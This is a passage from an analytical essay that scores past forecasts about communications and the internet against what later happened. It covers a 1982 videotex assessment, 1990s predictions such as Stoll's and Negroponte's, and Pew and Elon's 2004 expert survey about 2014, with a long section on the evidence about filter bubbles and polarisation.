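The thirty services are nearly all first-order effects. Baran had written about second-order effects in 1969, in *On the Impact of the New Communications Media upon Social Values*. He expected communication to replace so much travel that tall office buildings would become unnecessary and big cities might become as outdated as small farms. Neither has happened, and New York grew from about 7.1 million people in 1980 to 8.8 million in 2020. He also expected computers to replace some salesmen and other middlemen by giving consumers prices and specifications directly. This happened to travel agents, for example, about thirty years later.

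On politics, Baran asked whether members of different groups would still be able to talk to one another if there were enough television channels to keep every group wholly occupied, each with its own "models of reality". In Pool's scheme this is close to a type B prediction, because Baran named the use that would bring about the change. It cannot be judged, because he put it as a question and gave no date, and because researchers still dispute how much of today's political division comes from the media.

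### The electronic home of 1998

Eleven years after Baran's report, the same institute published a much broader forecast, a study of teletext and videotex commissioned by the US National Science Foundation. Both systems put pages of text and simple pictures on a home screen. With teletext, a broadcaster sent out the pages and the viewer picked one. Videotex had a two-way connection over a telephone line or cable, so users could also send messages, place orders or ask for information.

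The study was a "technology assessment", an attempt to work out the side effects of a technology before they occur. The institute's team first gathered information on the systems and the market, and published a background report in May 1981. It then estimated how many households would have the service. *Technology Could Transform* (Reinhold, 1982), a New York Times report, gives the estimate as 40% with two-way videotex by the end of the century, and adds that the speed of adoption would depend mainly on whether advertisers helped to pay. Finally, the team assumed the service was widespread, described an American home in 1998, and worked out what would follow for families, shops, offices and politics.

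Ogburn had followed the same order when he forecast the effects of aviation, and his forecasts failed because families never bought aircraft. The 1982 forecasts are a better test of this kind of reasoning because households eventually got a two-way information service, though it was the internet rather than videotex.

The verdicts below count the internet as a substitute for videotex. This may seem too generous, given that Bellamy got no credit for describing radio as a use of the telephone, but the 1982 team defined videotex by its function. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, quotes a definition of videotex as "the class of systems which provide electronic information to the home", which the internet fits. The verdicts also use the end of 2000 as the deadline throughout, which gives the 1998 scenario two extra years.

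| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 40% of households have two-way service | Happened |
| The home becomes a regular place of employment | Did not happen |
| Hours of work and home life blur | Happened in part |
| People shop from home | Happened in part |
| Consumers order goods that factories then make | Happened in part |
| Friendships form by interest rather than age and class | Happened in part |
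| A profession of information brokers appears | Happened in part |
| Home systems send out data about the people using them | Happened |
| The two-party system ends | Did not happen |

In August 2000, 41.5% of American households had internet access. The forecast of 40%, made eighteen years earlier, was very close, but probably lucky. The share rose so quickly, from 26% in December 1998 to more than 50% in 2001, that 40% was within five points of the true figure for only about a year.

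The team's forecasts for nearer dates also suggest luck. Walton reports the team's estimate that close to 40% of households could be using teletext by the early 1990s, but American broadcasters had mostly given it up by then. Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982) cites the same study's forecast that homes with interactive cable would rise from 60,000 in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, which did not happen either. A team that understood how fast such services would spread should have forecast 1990 more accurately than 2000.

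Companies in the early 1980s also overestimated how many households would have videotex by 1990. Carey records forecasts of between 4 million and 25 million, and even the lowest was four times too high.

Some people saw the problems at the time. Two days after the Times story appeared, Lauren Weinstein, who had three teletext services at home as part of a trial, posted objections on an electronic mailing list, preserved in HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982). Weinstein argued that advertisers would want more than a screen of 40 characters by 24 lines, and that families would not tie up their only telephone line. Weinstein also pointed out that in Britain, where the service was already on sale, mainly businesses used it, and that most trials had given the service away, so they gave no evidence of what people would pay. Weinstein predicted, too, that paid services would divide people who could afford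 access from people who could not. This divide did appear, and in 2000 about 78% of households with incomes above $75,000 were online, compared with 13% of those below $15,000.

The researchers expected people to do much of their work at a terminal at home, which would change the design of houses and even where people lived. They used the phrase "electronic cottage", which the futurist Alvin Toffler had made popular in *The Third Wave* two years before. The home did not become a regular place of employment by the deadline. The share of American workers who worked mainly at home rose from 2.3% in the 1980 census to 3.3% in 2000, but it had been about 7% in 1960, when there were more farmers and more doctors with a surgery in the house.

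The forecast about working hours was more accurate. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* quotes the researchers as expecting that someone working at home would not be "bound by the eight-to-five schedule". In 2001 about 15% of employed Americans did some work at home at least once a week, and roughly half of those were employees taking work home without extra pay. The boundary between work and home had blurred for some people, so the forecast "happened in part". But the researchers had mainly imagined workers choosing their own hours, while many of these workers kept their office hours and worked more in the evening.

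**Shopping and production.** By 2000 about a fifth of American adults had bought something online, but online sales were only about 1% of retail trade. The researchers also expected consumers to control manufacturing by ordering exactly what they wanted. Dell built each computer after the customer had chosen its parts, and by 2000 it took about half its orders online. Hardly anyone ordered a sofa or a pair of shoes that way. Dell had been building computers to order for telephone customers since the 1980s, so its online service extended an existing practice.

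**Friends and brokers.** The forecast was that electronic ties would replace school and work as the places where people found their friends, and that interests would replace age and class. There was no sign of either change by 2000, though tens of millions of Americans had used online groups for a hobby, an illness or a profession by 2001, which partly supports the forecast. The researchers also expected a new profession of brokers. A small trade of that name did exist, whose members searched databases for paying clients, but software took over most of the work before the profession could grow. One of the researchers' examples was a broker who finds the best deal on a used car, and by 2000 a buyer could look up car prices on a website for free.

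**Privacy.** The researchers warned that the systems would send "a stream of information" out of the home about what its occupants liked and did. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, found that 97% of the busy websites it sampled collected an email address or other identifying details. Advertising networks were also tracking people from site to site. This forecast came true and is the best of the set.

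**Politics.** In the scenario, networks of voters would put up their own candidates, on "maybe hundreds" of slates, and this "might mean the end of the two-party system". Citizens would also decide routine questions by electronic referendum and vote from home, an idea Pew put to its panel again in 2004. None of this happened, and the two main parties took about 96% of the vote in the 2000 presidential election.

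### Foresight or vague wording?

Five of these nine verdicts are "happened in part", and some of those five forecasts may have earned that verdict whatever happened. One check is to judge each forecast as if nothing had changed after 1982.

The forecasts about friends and brokers do badly on this check and deserve little credit, because a scorer could have found some evidence for either one without the internet. In 1982, plenty of people already had friends through chess, amateur radio or model railways, and credit bureaus and reference librarians already dealt in information for a living.

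The household forecast was much more accurate than an assumption of no change. According to the National Academies' *Information Technologies in the Home*, about 300,000 American households, fewer than 1%, had two-way cable in 1983. Anyone assuming no change would have missed the 2000 figure by about forty percentage points. The forecasts that home shopping would grow and work would spread into the evening also did better than that assumption, though less clearly, because people were already ordering from catalogues and taking papers home.

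The privacy forecast held up because its reasoning applied to any two-way service. The researchers saw that such a service has to receive users' requests, and that whoever receives the requests can keep them. This remained true when the screen, the wire and the company all changed. The forecast would have failed if the one-way system, teletext, had won, because teletext sends nothing back. The forecast of messaging held up in the same way. Elton observed that the industry at first saw videotex as a way to deliver published material, but that communication among users turned out to be very important. Telephone companies had earlier made roughly the same mistake. The 1982 team had at least included messaging in its list of uses.

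In each failed forecast, the researchers worked out what the technology would allow but gave too little weight to the people and rules that could prevent it. Working at home needed employers to agree to it. A hundred parties needed different election rules, because a small party usually wins nothing in a district that elects one member by simple majority, however well its supporters organise. Walton describes a similar forecast that families would decide on their children's electronic schooling by 1998, but nearly all American children were still going to school then, because parents needed somewhere for them to be during the day and the law generally required some schooling.

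Some forecasts also came true for reasons the team had not given. The team expected home banking to make branches less important and so to favour national "super banks". National banks did emerge in the 1990s, but chiefly because Congress allowed banks to open branches across state lines from 1994, and the number of branches kept rising for years. The team also thought the extended family might return if old people could earn money from electronic work at home. More Americans did live in households of several generations in 2000 than in 1980, but probably few of those households formed because grandparents could do such work.

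Overall, the study showed real foresight, mostly about how people would use a two-way service and what information it would collect about them. Perhaps two of the partial successes were due to vague wording, and the precision of the 40% figure was due to luck. The forecasts of large social reorganisation were the least accurate and the most likely to make the newspapers.

### Four thousand predictions

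The third archive is Elon University's collection of more than 4,000 predictions made from 1990 to 1995, the years when the World Wide Web and the first browsers appeared. In mid-2001 Lee Rainie of the Pew Internet & American Life Project suggested that the university repeat Pool's telephone study for the internet. According to Fox and colleagues, Anderson's class began work in spring 2003 with a list of 400 experts and ended up with statements by more than 800 people.

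Each record in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database lists the quotation, its date, topic and source, whether it is a direct quotation, and the name of the student who logged it. The students did not score the predictions, and the records include no deadlines, probabilities or outcomes.

The share of all 4,000 forecasts that came true would be a poor measure of how often experts were right, because the printed record overrepresents talkative forecasters and vivid forecasts. A monthly columnist could have dozens of entries, and someone who gave one careful speech only one. If the columnist repeated a single mistaken idea twelve times, it would count as twelve mistakes.

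The larger difficulty is that many predictions have no clear outcome. Suppose 1,200 of 4,000 predictions came true, 800 failed and 2,000 were too vague to judge. A scorer who drops the vague ones would report 60% accuracy, while one who counts them as failures would report 30%. There is no agreed rule for choosing between these methods.

A chapter in the 1995 book *Public Access to the Internet* said that new networks could develop in either of two opposite directions. They could bring the internet to everyone with a television set, or they could fill people's attention with home shopping and "a choice among 10,000 movies", crowding out the hope of a better informed democracy. Both possibilities look perceptive today, but the chapter can't be scored as a forecast because it gave no view on which was more likely.

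### Eight statements from 1990 to 1995

A small sample can at least show what the arguments were about. The eight statements below date from 1990 to 1995, concern what people or institutions would do, and are specific enough to argue over. Four come from people who were warning or doubting, and the other four from people who expected large changes. The sample excludes the best-known failed forecast of the period, the engineer Robert Metcalfe's prediction that the internet would collapse in 1996, because it was about the network rather than society.

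| Source | Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stoll, 1995 | No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Did not happen |
| Stoll, 1995 | Shops will not become obsolete, and selling online will not amount to much | First part happened; second did not |
| *Public Access to the Internet*, 1995 | Shopping and films may crowd out democratic hopes | Cannot be judged |
| Carey, 1991 | Home working will mostly mean professionals at home for part of the time | Happened |
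| Negroponte, 1995 | People will soon buy books and newspapers over the internet | Happened |
| Negroponte, 1995 | By 2005 Americans will spend more hours online than watching network television | Did not happen |
| Huber, 1995 | Computer and communications monopolies will not return in our lifetime | Did not happen |
| US Department of Transportation, 1993 | 7.5 to 15 million Americans will telecommute by 2002 | Did not happen |

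Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had become famous for catching a hacker, published his essay in *Newsweek* in February 1995. CNNMoney later listed two of its claims among five predictions about the web that were "dead wrong". The charge is fair for his claim about newspapers. American dailies sold about 58 million copies on an average weekday in 1995 and about 21 million in 2022, even counting digital subscriptions. In the same passage, Stoll mocked Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's Media Lab, for predicting that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and Amazon began selling books online that July.

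Stoll's essay replied to a list of promises about the internet, including that people would book flights and restaurants online and that shops would become obsolete. He asked why, if shops were becoming obsolete, his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. He added that there was no trustworthy way to send money online and that the network lacked salespeople. He did not write "No one will buy anything over the Web", which is CNNMoney's summary of his view. He was right that shops would survive. In 2024, they and other offline sellers still had about 84% of American retail sales. He was plainly wrong to dismiss the other promises, and wrong about the need for salespeople, whom many customers were glad to avoid.

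Stoll's mistake, an easy one to make, was to treat the internet of early 1995 as evidence about its future. His comparison with the mall showed how much people bought online then, but the important thing was how fast that figure was growing. He also complained, truthfully, that he had spent fifteen minutes online failing to find the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, a problem that search engines fixed within a few years.

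Stoll also complained of harassment, anonymous threats, and a crowd of voices with no editors. Readers today are often surprised by how current this sounds, but he was describing the internet of 1995. He did not say whether these problems would get better or worse with a billion more people online, so he deserves credit as an observer rather than a forecaster. When asked about the essay in 2010, he cheerfully agreed that he had been wrong.

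Asking consumers would not have settled the argument about shopping. A survey from the period, in Elon University's archive, asked the public about dozens of possible home services. Films and television on demand ranked highest, while people found electronic catalogues surprisingly hard to understand. Yet online shopping became a large business about ten years before online film did. Respondents already enjoyed films but had never tried electronic catalogues, and slow early connections could show films only as a small picture.

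The optimists did no better than Stoll. In *Being Digital*, Negroponte forecast that by 2005 Americans would spend more hours online than watching broadcast television. The forecast is one of the most useful of the period because it gives a date and a measure. People did move from television to the internet, but more slowly than he predicted, and in 2005 Americans still spent far more hours with broadcast television. Peter Huber, a lawyer, thought cheap communication would end "the world of computer and communications monopolies". The better evidence against him is a 2024 ruling by an American federal court that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. CNNMoney instead cites government surveillance, which is a separate issue from monopoly.

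The Department of Transportation gave the clearest numerical forecast of working from home. It estimated that two million Americans telecommuted in 1992 and expected between 7.5 and 15 million to do so by 2002. In 2001, about 3.4 million employees had a formal arrangement to be paid for work they did at home. Roughly ten million more took work home unpaid. Including them would bring the total within the forecast range, but they still commuted, and the department was interested in how many cars would stay off the road.

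Carey's forecast was the most successful of the eight, although he wrote that he aimed to identify what might influence the market, not to predict what would happen. He based it on what workers were already doing and what they wanted. In 1989 about 3% of the workforce worked at home full time, mostly in blue-collar jobs such as knitting, while about 35% were white-collar workers who did some work at home. Fewer than 10% of workers wanted to work only at home, but between 24% and 46% liked the idea of dividing their time between home and office. Carey concluded that any demand would probably come from professionals working at home part of the time.

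That described 2001 well. It also describes the years after the pandemic, an event that no forecast of home working in these archives had included. The share of Americans working mainly at home rose from under 6% in 2019 to about 18% in 2021, then fell to about 14% by 2023 as many office workers settled into spending some days at home and some at work. The equipment had been good enough for years, but it took the pandemic to make employers try home working. Many of their staff then chose the arrangement that workers in the 1980s had told interviewers they wanted.

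## The 2004 survey about the internet in 2014

After collecting old predictions for their archive, Pew and Elon asked for new ones. Their 2004 survey gave 1,286 people fourteen statements about 2014. Respondents could agree with each statement, disagree with it, challenge it or leave it blank, and then explain their answers in writing. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) lists twelve such surveys, starting with this one.

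Fox and colleagues first invited as many as they could of 200 "internet figures" from the archive. They gave each invitee an identification number and the invitees' friends a shared guest number, but anyone without either could take part by typing 999. People opened the survey's title page 1,892 times. The 1,286 "completes" include everyone who reached the sixth question, even if they gave up later. The share of respondents who left a statement blank rose from 15% on the first of the fourteen statements to 20% on the last two.

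According to Elon University's *The 2004 Survey*, nearly half of the respondents had started using the internet before 1993, and about 6% by 1982. The respondents worked at Microsoft, Harvard, the FBI, the Mayo Clinic and hundreds of other organizations. Most had office jobs and fast connections, and some noticed that this could mislead them. One respondent commented on the statement about working from home that "nobody is going to make cappuccinos in Starbucks from home."

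### Fourteen statements and their outcomes

Fox and colleagues tried to include about as many statements with good outcomes as with bad or neutral ones. The table lists the statements in order of agreement. If a statement combines claims that came out differently, each claim has its own verdict. The splits exclude people who challenged or skipped the statement.

| Statement about 2014 | Agree–disagree | Outcome | Verdict |
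|---|---|---|---|
| A devastating attack hits the network or the US power grid | 66%–11% | No attack caused a long outage of either by the end of 2014 | Did not happen |
| Networked devices bring more surveillance, and more arrests | 59%–15% | US mobile carriers answered 1.3 million official demands for customer data in 2011 | Surveillance: happened. Arrests: cannot be judged |
| Most students spend part of their school days in virtual classes | 57%–18% | 1.8 million distance-course enrolments among some 49 million public school pupils in 2009–10 | Did not happen |
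| Work and leisure blur, sharply altering family life | 56%–17% | In 2014, 35% of online workers said the internet and phones had lengthened their hours | Blurring: happened in part. Family life: cannot be judged |
| Independent creative works circulate freely and win wide attention | 54%–18% | YouTube passed a billion monthly users in March 2013 | Happened |
| All media stream, and a computer displaces the television | 53%–18% | Netflix had 39 million US streaming members in 2014, but Americans still watched 2.8 hours of television a day | Streaming: happened in part. Displacement: did not happen |
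| 90% of Americans go online from home over much faster connections | 52%–20% | 83% of homes had broadband at the end of 2013 | Happened in part |
| The vast majority of users can still easily share files anonymously | 50%–23% | File-sharing networks still worked in 2014, but US providers had been tracing and warning users since 2013 | Happened in part |
| Groups of zealots solidify and grow | 48%–22% | 874 antigovernment groups in America in 2014, against about 150 in 2004 | Happened |
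| Civic involvement rises substantially | 42%–29% | 25.3% of Americans volunteered in 2014, against 28.8% in 2004 | Did not happen |
| Online resources substantially improve health care's main problems | 39%–30% | Health spending rose from about 16% of the economy in 2004 to over 17% in 2014 | Did not happen |
| Much larger social networks increase trust | 39%–20% | Half of adult Facebook users had over 200 friends in 2014, but only 31% of Americans said most people can be trusted, no more than in 2004 | Networks: happened in part. Trust: did not happen |
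| Most people filter out opposing views, which polarises debate | 32%–37% | 21% of Americans held consistently liberal or conservative views in 2014, against 11% in 2004 | Filtering: happened in part. Polarisation: happened. Link: cannot be judged |
| Most Americans vote online, raising turnout | 32%–35% | Online ballots were open mainly to some military and overseas voters in 2014 | Did not happen |

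The broadband figure comes from POTs and PANs' *Predictions Ten Years Later*, a telecommunications consultant's check of the survey. It may make the forecast look more accurate than it was, since many homes had connections hardly faster than those of 2004. The statement was also based on the assumption that people would go online from home. By 2014, 58% of American adults had a smartphone, up from 35% three years earlier (MediaShift 2014, citing Pew's surveys), which let many of them go online away from home.

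POTs and PANs judges the file-sharing statement more harshly than the table does, because the music industry had shut down many file-sharing sites and legal services such as Spotify had replaced them. But the statement was about whether people could still copy files freely, and many could. Its doubtful words are "anonymous" and "vast majority". Eszter Hargittai, who studied people's online skills at Northwestern University, objected that the statement was not true even in 2004, because anonymous networks were too hard for the average user.

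POTs and PANs also treats the statement about social networks as a forecast about sites like Facebook, and concludes that only 39% expected such sites to be widespread. In 2004 the phrase "social networks" meant the people someone knew. Facebook was seven months old and open only to students at certain colleges. Many respondents expected people to have more contacts, but rejected the idea that trust would follow. One predicted that spam, online fraud and "rumor mongering" would prevent that trust.

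The creativity statement is unusual because the panel's votes were more accurate than its comments. More than half of the respondents agreed with it, but almost everyone who commented derided the idea that independent work would attract a large audience. One wrote that broadband would bring the public only "uncensored reality schlock shows and porn". YouTube opened the following year, and amateurs soon had audiences that were large even by television standards. It is impossible to judge whether this amounted to the predicted "age of creativity".

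The count of antigovernment groups is from the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism. Its separate count of hate groups rose much less, from 762 to 784. Fred Hapgood, a science writer, had asked whether the statement meant more zealots or just more groups of them, and expected only the number of groups to rise. That number did rise, but the counts don't show how many people belonged to the groups.

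### The attack that did not come

The forecast of a devastating attack came closer to consensus than any other in the survey, but it was wrong. Serious attacks occurred in those ten years, but none devastated the internet or the American grid. In 2007 floods of junk traffic disrupted banks, ministries and newspapers in Estonia for about three weeks. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, wrecked around a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. In April 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, but the power company rerouted electricity and avoided a blackout.

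Whether the forecast came true depends on what "devastating" means. Simson Garfinkel, a writer on computer security, replied that devastating attacks already happened every six to twelve months, unless the statement meant attacks that killed people. If attacks that killed no one count, the forecast had come true before the survey, and agreeing with it took no foresight. Hapgood thought the internet was too decentralised for an attack to take it down for 24 hours, and this more precise forecast was right.

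Respondents who expected the attack mostly argued from what attackers could do. One cited the growing number and sophistication of computer viruses as evidence of "capacity and motivation". Stuxnet showed that the capacity was real, but the respondents probably misjudged the motivation. Many of those able to do such damage were criminals, who needed a working network to steal from, or government agencies, which often preferred spying on a network to breaking it. Better defences may also have helped. American regulators approved mandatory security standards for the grid in 2008, though nobody can say whether these prevented an attack.

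The first blackout publicly attributed to hackers came in December 2015, when about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine lost power for a few hours. It does not count here because the prediction was for an attack in the United States by 2014.

### School days

According to the survey's statement on education, in ten years "most students" would spend at least part of their school days in virtual classes, grouped with others who shared their interests and skills. In 2009–10 there were 1.8 million enrolments in such classes, equal to less than 4% of the number of public school pupils, and some pupils enrolled more than once. Even if enrolments had tripled by 2014, at most about one pupil in nine could have been taking a virtual class.

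Universities came closer to the prediction, with about 28% of American students in higher education taking at least one distance course in the autumn of 2014. The statement refers to "school days" and "most students", so it has to include schoolchildren, who far outnumber university students. A scorer who thinks it meant only university students could use the 28% figure to justify "happened in part".

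Paraphrasing makes this forecast seem much more accurate. In their summary, Fox and colleagues wrote that 57% of the experts agreed virtual classes would become "more widespread" and that students might "at least occasionally" be in groups with others like them. That weaker forecast came true. POTs and PANs uses a similar paraphrase and rates the forecast partly true because online classes had become routine for many advanced degrees, but the statement respondents had agreed to was about most students.

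Some of the comments were more accurate than the vote. Several people who had taught online said online classes suited mature, highly motivated students. Another respondent predicted that Harvard and similar universities would not go virtual, and that being on campus would become a mark of status. Gary Bachula, who had worked at the university network Internet2, found schools and colleges far more resistant to change than he would have predicted ten years earlier.

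Bachula was not alone in this. When asked where the internet had fallen short in the previous decade, many respondents named education, Pew Research Center reports. The panel was disappointed that schools had not changed between 1994 and 2004, yet it predicted that they would be transformed by 2014. It would have forecast better by expecting the next decade to resemble the last. Virtual classes did reach most American pupils in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed the schools, but most went back to classrooms once they could.

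### Civic involvement

The statement on civic involvement predicted a substantial rise in membership of "groups of all kinds", including "perhaps even bowling leagues". This was a joking reference to political scientist Robert Putnam's book *Bowling Alone* (2000), which described how Americans had become less likely to join groups.

Participation in organized groups continued to decline. Volunteering fell by 3.5 percentage points, and the share of workers in trade unions fell from 12.5% in 2004 to 11.1% in 2014. Membership of bowling leagues also dropped sharply.

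The best argument for the forecast is that people moved their civic life online. In 2012 about 39% of American adults did something political on a social networking site, such as posting a link or joining a group. But the forecast was that membership would rise, and posting a link doesn't make someone a member of a group. Researchers also find that people who use social media take part more. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* describes a review of 36 studies in which over 80% of the estimated relationships between social media use and participation were positive. This is a correlation, though, and active people may use social media more. If social media had been making large numbers of Americans join groups, total membership should have risen unless something else was reducing it.

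Several respondents predicted this. Peter Levine, who studied civic engagement at the University of Maryland, expected membership of "disciplined, rule-based organizations" to keep falling and warned against counting mailing lists as associations. Mark Rovner, who advised charities on raising money online, thought people would come together around an issue, disperse, and regroup elsewhere. The Occupy protests of 2011 fit that description well. So does the ice bucket challenge of 2014, which raised over $100 million for motor neurone disease research and patients without participants having to attend a meeting. Ken Jarboe, of a Washington think tank, made the simplest objection, that the internet would not add any hours to the day.

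Levine and Rovner both expected the internet to change how people took part in groups, but neither thought it would make many more people want to take part. The panel as a whole, however, seems to have assumed that people had stayed out of groups because joining was inconvenient.

### Filter bubbles and polarisation

The statement on politics was that by 2014 most people would use the internet in a way that filtered out information challenging their views, and that this would further polarise debate and make it difficult or impossible to reach consensus on public problems.

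The evidence available in late 2004 was mixed. Pew had just reported that internet users were not shutting themselves off from opposing arguments. But according to *Jointly They Edit*, researchers who mapped the links between political blogs before that year's presidential election found that liberal and conservative blogs linked mainly to their own side. Both findings can be true because people who write political blogs care far more about politics than most internet users do.

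Filtering was common but far from universal. In a 2014 Pew survey, only about a quarter of Facebook users who saw political posts said the posts mostly or always matched their own views. The best measurements are from 2020, six years after the deadline. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, 14.7% from the other side, and the rest from sources without a clear leaning. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was political.

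The first claim came true in part. About 51% of users got more than half of their content from their own side, which is just enough to count as "most people", but only 20.6% got more than three quarters of it that way. The higher threshold seems closer to what the statement meant by filtering, because someone who gets 60% of their posts from like-minded sources still gets 40% from others.

Polarisation clearly rose, as the second claim predicted. The share of Americans with consistently liberal or consistently conservative opinions nearly doubled between 2004 and 2014, and in October 2013 a dispute in Congress closed much of the federal government for 16 days. It is harder to determine whether the internet was responsible.

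There are good reasons to doubt that the internet was the main cause of polarisation. Americans' dislike of the opposing party had been growing since the 1980s, before most of them had heard of the internet. In 2017 the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reported that polarisation had increased most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. Similarly, *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* found that Donald Trump did better than the trend, if anything, among groups less active online.

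Experiments can test the cause more directly. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed what consenting users saw and then surveyed them. In a study of 23,377 people, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content for three months, to 36% of what the treated users saw, compared with 54% for the control group. They found no detectable change in eight measures of attitude, including affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

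Another experiment replaced the engagement-ranked feed, in which software orders posts by how likely they are to hold the user's attention, with one that showed the newest posts first. Users saw slightly less from the other political side, 18.7% of content compared with 20.7%, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by a New York University research centre, adds that Facebook users saw 43% fewer uncivil posts and 69% more from untrustworthy sources. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that polarisation had not changed significantly after three months. Polarisation also did not change when researchers removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks, in the experiment described in *The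 Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

These experiments show that a few months of a different feed does not undo polarisation, but they are much weaker evidence about what caused it. Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds* notes that they leave out the cumulative effect of years of use. They also change the feeds of a small number of people, who still hear the same politicians and talk to the same friends as everyone else. If social media had polarised the politicians, that would affect treated and untreated users alike, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

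An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests how a ranked feed could keep affecting users' political views after they stop using it. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, but those who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. An experiment that only turns a ranked feed off could therefore miss the effects of first turning it on. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation.

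More targeted changes to the feed can have some effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to reorder political posts on X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, and tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. Some of the rankings favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added reliable news. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The gap had been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year for decades, so this reversed about two and a half years of growth.

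That effect is small, but it changes how the null results from 2020 should be read. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of about 0.03 standard deviations across their whole index of polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, so they could have missed an effect nearly four times as large. A feed designed to reduce polarisation may also work even if ordinary feeds never increased it.

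Other causal studies, in established democracies, did find that social media use and internet use in general increased polarisation, according to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*. But studies disagree about how this happens. In one experiment, seeing opposing views on Twitter made people more polarised, the reverse of what the 2004 statement assumed. In another, seeing news from the other side on Facebook reduced affective polarisation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, supports the 2004 assumption. In experiments it describes, people became more extreme after talking in like-minded groups, while mixed groups reduced affective polarisation.

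The internet probably contributed to polarisation in America, but the evidence can't establish how much it had contributed by 2014, or whether filtering was the reason. Because the causal claim can't be judged, the verdict on the whole statement is mixed. The panel's "disagree" answers are just as hard to score. Panellists who disagreed because they expected most people to still come across opposing views were largely right. Keith Fulton, an executive at the telephone company Verizon, disagreed because he expected the level of political debate to rise as more people went online, and he was wrong. Pew returned to the subject in 2008 with a statement about tolerance.

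### Newspapers, schools and religion

Before the fourteen statements, respondents rated how much the internet would change eleven institutions or activities over the next decade, from 1 for no change to 10 for radical change. News organisations and publishing came first, with an average of 8.46. Education followed at 7.98, workplaces at 7.84, health care at 7.63, politics and government at 7.39, and the arts at 7.18. International relations, the military, families and neighbourhoods scored between 6 and 7, and religion came last at 4.69.

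The panel was right about news. American newspapers' advertising revenue, including from their websites, fell from about $48 billion in 2004 to about $20 billion in 2014. Their newsrooms shrank from about 54,000 journalists to about 33,000. The *Rocky Mountain News* in Denver closed in 2009, and by 2024 more than a third of the American newspapers published in 2005 no longer existed.

One respondent predicted the "slow death of newspapers" because blogs, chat rooms, news sites and online games would take away readers' attention. Newspapers did lose readers, but they raised their prices, and their revenue from readers stayed at about $11 billion a year. Their advertising revenue collapsed. Classified advertisements alone brought in nearly $17 billion in 2004 but less than $5 billion by 2012, because people could sell a car or fill a job online for little or nothing. Dan Gillmor, a technology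 journalist, came closest to explaining this when he wrote that businesses with high margins from "being in the middle of transactions" would find their existence at risk. James Brancheau, a media analyst, also foresaw that new companies would build their distribution around advertising revenue, and gave Google and Starbucks as examples.

A third of the panel gave news the maximum score of 10. Newspaper advertising was still growing in 2004 and peaked in 2005, so anyone extending the trend would have missed the fall that followed. This is one of the few forecasts in the survey that clearly beat a simple baseline.

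The experts were wrong to rank education second for expected change. Computers and online materials were common in schools by 2014, but the school day was nearly the same as in 2004. The arts, which they ranked sixth, changed far more. American revenue from recorded music fell from about $12 billion in 2004 to about $7 billion in 2014, and a growing share came from streaming.

Jordi Barrat i Esteve, a researcher on electronic voting, explained the order by saying that institutions based on exchanging information would change most. He counted the media, education and the arts among them. His rule works for newspapers and music, which sold information on paper and plastic, materials people no longer needed, but not for schools, which also look after children and award qualifications.

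Religion's position at the bottom is harder to score. The share of American adults with no religion rose from about 16% in 2007 to about 23% in 2014, a large change for seven years. But the panel was rating only change caused by the internet, and nobody has established how much of this rise the internet caused.

### Counting the panel's calls

More respondents agreed than disagreed with twelve of the fourteen statements. The exceptions were the statements about politics and online voting. Agreeing with every statement is therefore an obvious baseline, since it takes no expertise and gives the same answer as the panel on the other twelve.

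The results depend on how the scorer treats statements that combine several predictions, and predictions that only partly came true. If a statement counts as true only when every part that can be judged fully happened, three pass, the ones about surveillance, creative works and zealots. Nine pass under a lenient rule that requires only one predicted event to have happened at least in part.

| Who makes the calls | Right, strict scoring | Right, lenient scoring |
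|---|---|---|
| The panel | 5 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Always agree | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Always disagree | 11 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

These scores don't show much skill in the panel's forecasts. At best, the panel beats a rule of always agreeing by two statements, both of which it rejected. Under lenient scoring the two tie, because the panel gains a point on online voting and loses one on politics. Always disagreeing scores very well under strict scoring, but only because so many of the statements combine several claims.

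Stronger agreement also did not go with greater accuracy. With lenient scoring, five of the seven statements with the most agreement came true, as did four of the seven with the least. The statement with the most agreement, about the devastating attack, did not come true at all.

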